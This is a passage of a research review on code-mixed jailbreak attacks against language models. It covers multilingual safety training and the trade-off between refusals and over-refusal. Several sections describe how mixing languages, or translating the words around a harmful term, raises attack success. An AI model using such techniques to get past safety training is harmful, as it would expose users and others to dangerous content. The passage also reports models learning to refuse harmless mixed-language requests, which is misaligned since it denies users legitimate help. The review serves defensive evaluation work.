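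GPT-4o's refusal and attack success rates in English add up to more than 100% because the refusal measure counts any reply that contains a refusal phrase, even if the reply also contains harmful content. At least 12.8% of its English replies contained both. On code-mixed prompts, the two rates add up to about 80%, so at least a fifth of the replies contained neither a refusal phrase nor harmful content. For Claude, that share was at least 30%.

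In a further experiment with GPT-4o and Llama 3 (8B), Yoo and colleagues found that attacks became more successful as they mixed in more languages. Even prompts that combined just two languages were more successful than prompts in one.

Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, tested such two-language prompts on three small open models. About 60% of each prompt was in one of ten non-English languages, which also supplied the grammar, and the rest was in English. One set contained generic harmful requests, and a smaller set contained culture-specific requests. The table gives average attack success in percent.

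| Model | Generic, English | Generic, mixed | Local, English | Local, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4B | 9.2 | 67.6 | 36.6 | 68.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8 | 49.1 | 74.8 | 84.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.2 | 72.1 | 74.2 | 84.7 |

The rise in attack success from about 9% to 69% that Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee later summarised applies only to phi-4B, and the published table puts the second figure slightly lower. The rates above 90% in Arabic and Hindi come from Llama on local prompts, whose English versions already succeeded 77% and 80% of the time. Code-mixing made every model less safe on average, but those two rates reflect Llama's poor handling of local harms in any language more than the effect of mixing.

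The size of the increase is also uncertain. All the English rates for generic prompts are multiples of 1/74, as they would be with 74 prompts per culture, but most of the mixed rates aren't. The two columns therefore probably cover different numbers of replies. GPT-4o also gave each reply a single yes-or-no verdict on whether it violated norms of cultural respect, safety or neutrality, so a prejudiced generalisation could count the same as dangerous instructions.

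In a follow-up on Mistral-7B, Banerjee and colleagues kept the prompts in English and translated only selected words. Fully mixed Bengali prompts had succeeded 64% of the time. The rate was 28% with only the most toxic word in Bengali and 18% with the two most toxic words. Translating less toxic words worked much better, succeeding about 65% of the time on average across the ten languages, compared with 72% for fully mixed prompts.

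The researchers conclude that the words around a harmful term help the model recognise bad intent, so translating those words does more damage. But some of the translated harmful words may have been milder. In one example, "psychopaths" became *pagol*, a Bengali word for mad people, and the model answered a question about them. Either way, a developer who tests a model only on English prompts with a few translated nouns could get too favourable a result.

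Neither study isolates the effect of training on translated data, because both tested finished models without varying their safety training data. A high attack success rate could mean that the model was trained on few translated refusals, or that it was trained on many and they didn't carry over to code-mixed prompts.

### When a safe reply isn't a refusal

Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* describes a volunteer project on Tiny Aya, an open multilingual model. The team generated harmful prompts that mix English with Hindi or Romanian, and native or near-native speakers checked them. The team labelled many of the model's replies "confused" because they were in the wrong language, treated the prompt as something to translate, or were incoherent. These replies were neither refusals nor harmful answers.

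Before the team fine-tuned the model, a simple safe-or-unsafe score would have counted 96% of its replies as safe, but only 66% were real refusals and about 30% were confused. The post gives no sample size and the work is unfinished, so these percentages may change. The confusion is unlikely to be unique to Tiny Aya, since the CSRT results show a similar gap. It also occurs with harmless requests. When Yoo and colleagues gave GPT-4o general-knowledge questions, its comprehension fell from 98.9% in English to 83.2% in mixed text.

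The confused replies matter because a better model, or more training, could turn them into refusals or harmful answers. If Tiny Aya learned to understand the mixed prompts that now confuse it and refused them all, its attack success rate would stay at about 4%. If it answered them all, the rate would rise to about 34%.

This makes a safe-or-unsafe score especially misleading for judging translated training data. If the data taught Tiny Aya to refuse most of the prompts that used to confuse it, refusals might rise from 66% to 90%, but the safety score would still be 96%, as if the training had done nothing. If the data improved the model's understanding without teaching it to refuse, the score would fall, even though the model was no better at refusing before the training.

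### What a sound test has to record

A sound test of mixed prompts records refusal, harm and comprehension separately, because one reply can combine them in several ways. Possible replies to the mixed question about the neighbour's door show the difference:

| Reply | Refuses? | Harmful? | Understands? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to help enter someone else's home | Yes | No | Yes |
| Explains how to open the lock | No | Yes | Yes |
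| Declines, then explains how to open the lock | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explains that *vecino* means "neighbour" | No | No | No |

A reply can also be partly harmful. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a test in four Indian languages, has separate categories for replies that give limited unsafe information and replies that only hint at it.

The test also needs harmless mixed prompts to measure over-refusal. These also help check comprehension, since a stock reply such as "I can't help with that" doesn't show whether the model understood the prompt. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 open models in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* and concluded that refusal rates are a poor measure of safety, because a model can refuse harmless prompts and still comply with harmful ones. Over-refusal also varies by language. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a test in South Asian languages, one version of Mistral-7B refused 61.6%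 of the harmless prompts in Punjabi.

Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) used a similar design in *SpeechJBB*, but with spoken prompts. They turned 100 harmful requests and 100 matching harmless ones into synthetic speech in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and in every two-language mixture of these. Native speakers checked the prompts. The table shows how nine audio models responded, on average, to the harmful prompts.

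| Spoken prompt | Refused | Off topic | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 81.5% | 2.0% | 16.4% |
| English and another language | 79.3% | 3.7% | 17.0% |
| Two languages other than English | 69.8% | 9.3% | 20.9% |

On average, mixing English with another language made almost no difference to how often models gave harmful answers, and three of the models gave fewer. Mixtures without English led to more harmful answers. Part of that increase may come from the absence of English rather than from mixing, because the single-language average includes English, usually the safest language. The automated judge also agreed with human annotators least often on these mixtures, 77% of the time, and most disagreements were over whether a reply was harmful or just off topic.

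The harmless requests help separate confusion from unsafe behaviour. The models carried out 70.9% of them when they were written in one language but only 55.7% in mixtures without English, so mixing made requests harder to understand. Ceccatelli and colleagues argue that poor comprehension alone should have reduced harmful answers, yet these became more common. This is a reasonable argument that confusion is not the whole explanation, although the increase is small enough for the judge's errors to matter.

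The models were also told to restate each request in English and check its intent before answering. This raised GPT-4o's refusal rate by 1.6 points to 88.2% on harmful prompts, and by 78.5 points to 89.3% on harmless ones. Testing only harmful prompts would have shown a slight improvement in safety but not the much larger rise in refusals of harmless prompts.

To test whether translated data helps with code-mixed prompts, a developer could train two copies of one chat model on equal amounts of safety data, one in English only and the other mostly translated. The developer would then give both copies the same new code-mixed requests, some harmful and some harmless, written or corrected by bilingual speakers. If the copy trained on translations refused more of the harmful requests than the English-trained copy, but no more of the harmless ones, the safety training would have carried over from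 the translations to code-mixed prompts. If it refused more of both, it would probably have learned to treat code-mixing itself as a reason to refuse.

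## What does training on code-switched safety data achieve?

No published experiment appears to have compared a chat model trained to refuse word-swapped harmful prompts with a copy trained on full translations of the same prompts. The nearest results suggest that training on word-swapped prompts would work, within limits. A chat model trained on real Singlish prompts learned to refuse nearly all the harmful ones. A small guard model trained on Bangla prompts with swapped-in foreign words recognised most harmful prompts written wholly in Bangla, though a copy trained on pure Bangla did better. The main risk is over-refusal, because a model can learn to treat language mixing itself as a sign of harm.

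### How close the evidence comes

Two recent surveys also suggest that no one has directly compared code-switched and fully translated safety training data. Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of safety in low-resource languages, and they describe no test of training on mixed versus translated versions of the same prompts. Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era*, recommend adding code-mixed adversarial prompts to safety training, but their discussion of safety cites no experiment that tried it.

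Other experiments each share something with the missing one. The table lists them from the closest to the most distant.

| Experiment | What it shares | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A chat model trained on Singlish | Mixed prompts paired with refusals | A copy trained on translations |
| A guard model trained on Bangla | The same prompts in whole and mixed form | Refusals, since the model only assigns labels |
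| A language model trained on mixed Korean and English | Attack success measured after training | Safety data |
| Classifiers trained on word-swapped English | Dictionary swapping during fine-tuning | Harmful prompts and a chat model |
| Models pretrained with or without mixed web pages | Translated text compared with mixed text | Fine-tuning and safety data |

### A chat model trained on Singlish

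Singlish combines English with words and grammar from Chinese, Malay and Tamil, so Singlish training data is code-switched text that people wrote themselves. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) used it to train SEA-Lion, which is a version of Llama 3 8B for Southeast Asian languages and had no explicit safety training. They took posts from a Singapore forum and several subreddits and placed each one in a conversational template. GPT-4o wrote refusals for the harmful prompts, and SEA-Lion's own replies were used for the harmless ones. The training and test sets each had 12,500 harmful and 12,500 harmless prompts.

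Besides SFT and DPO, the researchers tried Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single responses marked good or bad instead of from pairs. KTO could therefore use the harmless prompts, which had only good responses and so couldn't be used for DPO.

| Training | Toxic replies to harmful prompts | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
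| SFT | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| DPO, harmful prompts only | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |
| SFT, then DPO on harmful prompts only | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| SFT, then KTO on harmful prompts only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% |
| SFT, then KTO on both kinds | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |

After SFT alone, the model refused almost every harmful Singlish prompt and still answered nearly all the harmless ones. The training also had some effect beyond Singlish, since toxicity on ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated statements about minority groups, fell from 19.5% to 9.8% after SFT and to 5.9% after SFT and KTO.

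Lim and colleagues claim a 99% reduction in toxicity, but the toxicity rate in their table fell by only 83%. The 99% matches a different measure, the share of harmful prompts the model didn't refuse, which fell from 90.7% to 0.4%. After SFT and KTO, at least 8.3% of the replies counted as both refusals and toxic. The toxicity classifier may have flagged refusals that repeated an offensive word, since GPT-4o had a list of harmful Singlish terms when it wrote the training refusals.

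The templates may have made the task easier than it looks. The researchers wrote 21, then removed ten from the harmless half because those ten tended to draw out unsafe replies, so they appeared only with harmful posts. If the test prompts used the same templates, the model could have refused some prompts because of the template alone.

The study also has no copy of the model trained on standard English or on translations. Singlish vocabulary is mostly English, so training on English refusals might have achieved much of the same result. One finding from Singapore counts against translated data. Lemofouet and colleagues report that the developers of LionGuard 2, a guard model for local content that includes Singlish, found that naively translated training data lowered the model's performance.

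### The same Bangla prompts in three forms

*BanglaShield* (2026), a guard model for Bangla by Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, comes closest to a controlled comparison of all-Bangla and code-mixed text. The team collected 10,245 Bangla prompts from five safety datasets and a set of product reviews. Most of the harmful sources had been translated or adapted from English. The researchers labelled each prompt safe, offensive, harmful or severe, and produced it in Bangla script, in Latin letters and in code-mixed form. The 7,172 training prompts gave 21,516 examples, and the team kept all versions of a prompt in the same data split.

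To mix the languages, they translated each prompt into English, Hindi or Urdu, aligned the translation with the original, and replaced 35% to 50% of the words that had a counterpart with their translations. The mixing ratio in the test set averaged 40%. These prompts take their sentence structure and most of their words from Bangla, unlike an English question with a few Spanish nouns, where English is the base language.

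They then fine-tuned MuRIL, a 237-million-parameter language model for Indian languages, on all three forms together and on each form alone. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four labels, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Trained on | Tested on Bangla script | Tested on code-mixed | Tested on Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 87.2 | 76.3 | 39.4 |
| Code-mixed | 81.2 | 85.9 | 42.9 |
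| Latin letters | 44.7 | 34.6 | 80.2 |
| All three | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |

The model trained only on mixed text scored just six points lower on pure Bangla than the model trained on pure Bangla. On mixed text, the model trained on pure Bangla scored nearly ten points lower than the one trained on mixed text. Training on either form therefore prepared the model fairly well for the other, but the best single form to train on was the one being tested.

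The six-point loss would probably be larger for a developer who starts from English seed prompts. The BanglaShield model was trained at a mixing ratio of 40%, so most of each prompt was still in Bangla, with Bangla word order. English prompts with 20% of the words swapped would contain far less of the target language and none of its grammar.

Training on Bangla script or on mixed prompts did not prepare the model for Bangla written in Latin letters. Kabir and colleagues conclude that a stable guard model needs Latin-letter data plus at least one of the other two forms. This is plausible, but they trained only on single forms or on all three, so they have no direct evidence on any pair. Many people also type Bangla and English together entirely in Latin letters, which none of the three forms covers because the mixed prompts keep Bangla words in Bangla script.

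The fully trained model labelled at most 1.0% of unsafe prompts as safe in any form, but the safe prompts in the test were unusually easy to tell apart from the unsafe ones. Of the 698 safe prompts, 576 were customer complaints that a program had made by inserting product reviews into templates, and the model labelled every complaint as safe. A model could do well on this test by learning what a complaint looks like, so the scores give little idea of how the trained model would treat a harmless question about poisons or locks.

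As a caution, the researchers cite a 2021 study in which synthetic mixed text improved models less than real mixed text did. Nobody checked the researchers' own mixed prompts by hand. In one, a customer asks how to get help from a seller, but the program replaced the Bangla word for "help" with the English word "for". The test prompts came from the same program as the training prompts, so the score of 88.3 measures how well the model handles this artificial mixing. The model could do worse on messages from bilingual speakers. Filtering may help a little, since Gupta and colleagues describe a 2023 translation study in which a smaller, filtered set of synthetic mixed text worked better than the full set.

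On the same test prompts, six current chat models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, complied on average with 35.8% of the harmful and severe requests in Bangla script and 36.6% of the mixed versions. Because mixing of this kind barely raised compliance above its level in plain Bangla, training on mixed prompts would be worthwhile for these models mainly if it also improved their refusals in plain Bangla.

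### Mixed text without any safety data

Mixed-language text might make a model safer by connecting the two languages, even if none of the text concerns harmful requests. *Code-Switching Curriculum Learning for Multilingual Transfer in LLMs* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2024), whose lead author also led the work on CSRT, tested this with Korean. The researchers trained Qwen 2 in three stages of a billion tokens each, first on sentences that mixed Korean and English words, then on passages that alternated Korean and English sentences, and finally on ordinary text in each language. GPT-4o generated the word-level mixtures from pairs of translated sentences.

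They compared the 1.5-billion-parameter version with one trained only on ordinary Korean and English text by giving both harmful prompts in English, Korean and a mixture of the two.

| Test prompts | Attack success, ordinary text | Attack success, mixed text first | Comprehension, ordinary text | Comprehension, mixed text first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.3% | 27.0% | 90.1% | 90.4% |
| Korean | 34.8% | 34.1% | 84.7% | 86.7% |
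| Mixed | 38.6% | 35.2% | 80.3% | 85.4% |

Yoo and colleagues describe the curriculum-trained model as more robust, but the differences are small. If each score was calculated from the 315 prompts of the original test sets, the largest fall in attack success is about 11 prompts, and the fall in Korean is about two. Comprehension of mixed prompts improved more clearly, by five points, while refusals rose by only two, from 68.2% to 70.1%. Training on general mixed text seems to have helped the model understand mixed requests much more than refuse them, so a developer would still need safety data.

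### Word swapping and translation on ordinary tasks

Researchers have compared mixed and translated text more often outside safety, mostly with older models. CoSDA-ML, the dictionary method from 2020, is the usual starting point. It replaces words in a task's English training examples with dictionary translations and keeps the labels, such as whether a review is positive. It improved zero-shot transfer, where the model has no training examples for the task in the test language, on five tasks in 19 languages. This result supports word swapping over training on English data alone, but it doesn't establish that swapping matches training on translated data, which would give the model whole sentences in the test language.

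Later work refined the training objective. As Mazumder and Anil describe, a 2021 method by Zheng and colleagues, known as xTune, also penalises the model if its predictions for an example and an altered copy differ. In outline,

loss = task loss + λ · D( p(label | x), p(label | x′) ),

where x is the original, x′ is the copy, D measures how far apart the two predictions are, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The copy can be a word-swapped sentence or a machine translation, so the same recipe accommodates both kinds of data. For safety, the penalty could compare the probability of starting a refusal after the English prompt with the probability after its mixed or translated copy. Qin and colleagues' self-distillation rests on a similar idea.

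One early comparison favoured mixing languages within a sentence. In a 2020 method that Mazumder and Anil cite, researchers built mixed-language sentences from translated sentence pairs and pretrained a model on them. The model did better than an earlier one pretrained on translated pairs, both at translation and at XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. Because the mixed sentences were made from translations, the result supports mixing as a way of presenting translated text but is not evidence that dictionary substitution can replace translation.

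The most controlled recent experiment suggests the opposite. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models of 1.35 billion parameters from scratch on English paired with French, German or Spanish. About 2% of the web pages they started with contained two languages. Of these, 14% were parallel documents, in which text in one language is a translation of text in the other, and 72% were code-switched documents, such as forum posts or articles with foreign quotations. The rest combined unrelated text. They removed all the bilingual pages, then added back either the parallel or the code-switched ones.

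| Task | All web text | No bilingual pages | Parallel pages added back | Code-switched pages added back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (BLEU) | 22.3 | 9.8 | 20.2 | 12.4 |
| Answering questions about a text in another language (XQuAD) | 30.4 | 27.5 | 31.7 | 29.5 |
| Finding answers to questions in another language (MLQA) | 21.7 | 23.2 | 22.1 | 19.7 |
| Inference in French, German and Spanish (XNLI) | 44.2 | 43.2 | 43.9 | 43.8 |

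Parallel pages restored nearly all the lost translation quality, although there were only about a fifth as many of them as code-switched pages. Neither kind made much difference on the other tasks. Mazumder and Anil conclude that, in general, parallel data accounts for more of the gain where it exists. The experiment supports this well for translation. It suggests that a model of these languages needs neither kind for inference, the task most like judging whether a prompt is harmful. However, the inference scores are low, with guessing at about 33%, so a real difference might not show up in models this weak.

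Word-swapped training data puts a foreign word exactly where its English equivalent belongs, which could make the connection between the two words much easier to learn than it is from the code-switched pages. A forum post in two languages, for example, usually adds new content in each of them.

Deliberate mixing did help in a smaller experiment. *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni* (Rooryck, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to add code-switching to a 100-million-word corpus in English, Dutch and Chinese, then pretrained small models on the original and mixed versions. Models that progressed from mixed words to mixed sentences to ordinary text did better on a standard set of language tests than models trained without mixing. Mixing also made the internal representations of translated sentences more similar, especially between languages with different scripts. Shao and colleagues studied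 only languages written in the Latin alphabet, where shared words and names may already provide some of that similarity. Mixing may therefore help more with Bangla or Korean than with Spanish.

### Would these gains carry over to refusal?

Word swapping could plausibly help a model refuse harmful requests in other languages. Before refusing, a model has to judge whether a request is harmful, which resembles the tasks on which word swapping has worked. Many chat models already judge this well in English. If swapping taught a model that *cerradura* means "lock", the model might respond to Spanish requests about breaking locks as it does to English ones, without any Spanish refusals in the training data. In the Singlish study, refusal itself was also easy to teach with mixed prompts.

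Differences between the tasks make full carry-over less likely, though. A chat model can recognise harm without refusing. It also has to write the refusal in the user's language, and swapped words in the prompt give it no practice at that. In the pretraining experiment, the English-German model trained without bilingual pages often left its translations in English and produced German only 43.6% of the time. Adding code-switched pages raised that to only 45.2%, while adding parallel pages raised it to 89.7%.

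Safety also depends on fine distinctions between words. Shao and colleagues used representations from the middle of the network to test how well their models matched sentences and words with their translations. Without bilingual pages, sentence matching fell only from 93.7% to 92.5%, but word matching fell from 68.7% to 55.1%. The models kept the gist but lost detail, for example by translating "kids" as the German for "family". The gist is often enough for inference, but a model that confuses an illegal drug with a medicine can understand the gist of a request and still respond wrongly. Dictionary swapping gives a model practice with individual words, but sometimes with the wrong ones, so it could help or hurt the model's ability to make these distinctions.

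The older gains came from much weaker models than current ones. Fine-tuning on swapped words could add a lot when a model had barely connected two languages, but a chat model that already converses in Spanish has less to gain from individual Spanish words. Word-swapped safety data would probably improve refusal of mixed-language prompts more than refusal of prompts wholly in the target language, and would probably help most in languages the model handles only moderately well.

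### How much of each prompt to mix

Nobody seems to have varied the mixing ratio in safety training data and measured the effect on refusal. Mazumder and Anil found that even for ordinary tasks, researchers seldom compare different amounts of switching or different choices of which words to switch. They also consider it unsettled how much mixed data a model needs to improve in the languages being mixed.

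Kabir and colleagues grouped their Bangla test prompts by mixing ratio, from below 38% to 46% and above. Existing language models were 1.5 to 2.0 points less accurate on the mixed version in every group, so extra mixing made no visible difference within that range. This is only a hint about how the ratio matters in training data, because the range is narrow and these models hadn't trained on the mixed prompts.

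A developer therefore has to decide what share of the English words to replace by reasoning about the goal. If the goal is to handle prompts written wholly in the target language, a low share is a poor choice because the model can still recognize the harm from the remaining English words. If the goal is to serve bilingual users, the share should match how they write, which a developer can measure in a sample of their messages. Training on a range of shares is a sensible precaution, since a model trained only at 30% could learn patterns specific to that level.

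Which part of the prompt to mix may matter as much as the ratio. Gupta and colleagues recommend COMMIT, a 2024 method that keeps the task instructions in English and mixes only the content, so that the model doesn't misinterpret the task. In safety data, that would mean leaving a system prompt or an output format in English and mixing the user's request.

The benefit of mixing also depends on the amount of ordinary text in the target language. When Yoo and colleagues raised the amount of ordinary Korean and English text from one billion tokens to eight billion and kept the mixed text fixed, the mixed-text model's advantage in Korean knowledge shrank. If safety data behaves the same way, mixed prompts would be most useful to a developer who has few translated ones.

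### When mixing becomes a sign of harm

If a developer adds mixed-language versions of the harmful prompts but leaves the harmless ones in English, every mixed-language prompt in the data ends in a refusal. The model can then lower its loss by refusing whenever two languages appear together. A model that learned this would decline "How can I get back into my own *casa* if I've lost the *llave*?" (*casa* means "house" and *llave* means "key").

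The strength of this false cue depends on how unequally the mixing is spread. If mixing is otherwise unrelated to what a prompt asks, then

odds of harm given content and mixing = odds given content × P(mixed | harmful) / P(mixed | harmless).

If half the harmful prompts but only 5% of the harmless ones mix languages, the last factor is 10. Adding a few Spanish words to a question with a 5% chance of being harmful, based on content alone, would then raise that estimate to 34%. If the shares are equal, the factor is 1 and mixing languages doesn't change the estimate.

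Equal shares at the start may become unequal after quality checks. MSafeTemp's final judge, for example, rejected a far larger share of the harmless twins than of the harmful prompts. A filter with a similar bias would leave too few harmless mixed prompts, so the developer should compare the shares after filtering. The mixing ratio, language and script also need to match between harmful and harmless prompts. If Hindi words appeared mostly in harmful prompts and French words mostly in harmless ones, the model could learn to treat Hindi as a sign of harm.

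In the Singlish experiment, DPO used only harmful prompts, so a refusal was always the preferred response, and the model learned to refuse 69.4% of harmless Singlish prompts too. When SFT on both harmful and harmless prompts came first, it still refused 24.0%. KTO on harmful prompts alone did no better, but with KTO on both kinds, the model refused only 1.0%. The choice of prompts therefore mattered far more than the choice between DPO and KTO. The researchers measured over-refusal only in Singlish, so the model may have learned to refuse Singlish in particular or to refuse almost everything.

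An unfamiliar written form can cause more false alarms even without such training. On the Bangla test, Llama Guard 3 flagged 1.0% of safe prompts in Bangla script and 19.8% of the same prompts in Latin letters. Mixing had a milder effect. All six chat models flagged more safe prompts as unsafe when the prompts were mixed, but the largest rise, for Llama 4 Maverick, was from 0.6% to 4.3%. Most of the safe prompts were the templated complaints, and questions on more sensitive topics could produce more false alarms.

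Every prompt in BanglaShield appears in all three forms with the same label, so the form can't predict the label. Developers of chat models can copy that design, but it only stops language mixing from being a cue, so they still need harmless prompts that closely match the harmful ones. They also can't rely on a larger model instead of such data. Neuwinger and colleagues found across a range of leading models that size alone didn't remove the trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and answering similar harmless ones.

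The artificial style of word-swapped text can also be a subtler cue. A model may learn to respond to that style and behave differently with real mixed-language messages. The harmless test prompts should therefore come from bilingual speakers, and each should have an English version. If the model refuses 4% of the English versions and 12% of the mixed ones, the extra eight percentage points come from the language mixing, since the requests are the same.

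### Training on both forms together

A developer who has translated the seed prompts can make mixed versions with little extra work and train on both. In the Bangla experiment, training on all three forms gave the best score on each of them. Compared with training on the tested form alone, the combined set improved the score by only 0.6 points on Bangla script, which could be chance in a single training run, and by 2.4 points on mixed prompts. The combined set was also three times as large, so part of the 2.4-point gain may come from more training. Adding the other forms didn't make the model worse at Bangla script.

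The Korean study has results for more combinations. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a Korean knowledge test, where guessing would score 25%, and its score for English-to-Korean translation quality, where higher is better.

| Further training | Korean knowledge | Translation into Korean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 52.4 |
| Ordinary Korean and English text | 29.0 | 55.0 |
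| Word-level mixed text | 37.8 | 53.8 |
| Both of these | 38.6 | 59.2 |
| Both, plus alternating sentences, in random order | 38.5 | 61.2 |
| The same three, from most mixed to unmixed | 39.1 | 63.8 |

Mixed text accounted for most of the gain in knowledge, while translation improved much more when the model was trained on both kinds of text. This fits the idea that swapped words connect the vocabularies and that the model learns to write the language from whole sentences. The combined sets may also have contained more text, which could again explain some of the improvement. The effect of order is easier to isolate in the last two rows, which used the same text. Order added 2.6 points in translation but only 0.6 in knowledge.

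For safety data, the equivalent would be to start with mixed prompts and finish with full translations. The last examples would then match what most users of the target language write, and would train the model on complete refusals in that language. But the model might lose some of what it learned about mixed prompts. Rooryck and colleagues found that the alignment between languages persisted through later training on unmixed text, which is encouraging, but they didn't test refusal. A developer who needs the model to handle both kinds of prompt could keep some mixed examples, harmful and harmless, in the final stage.
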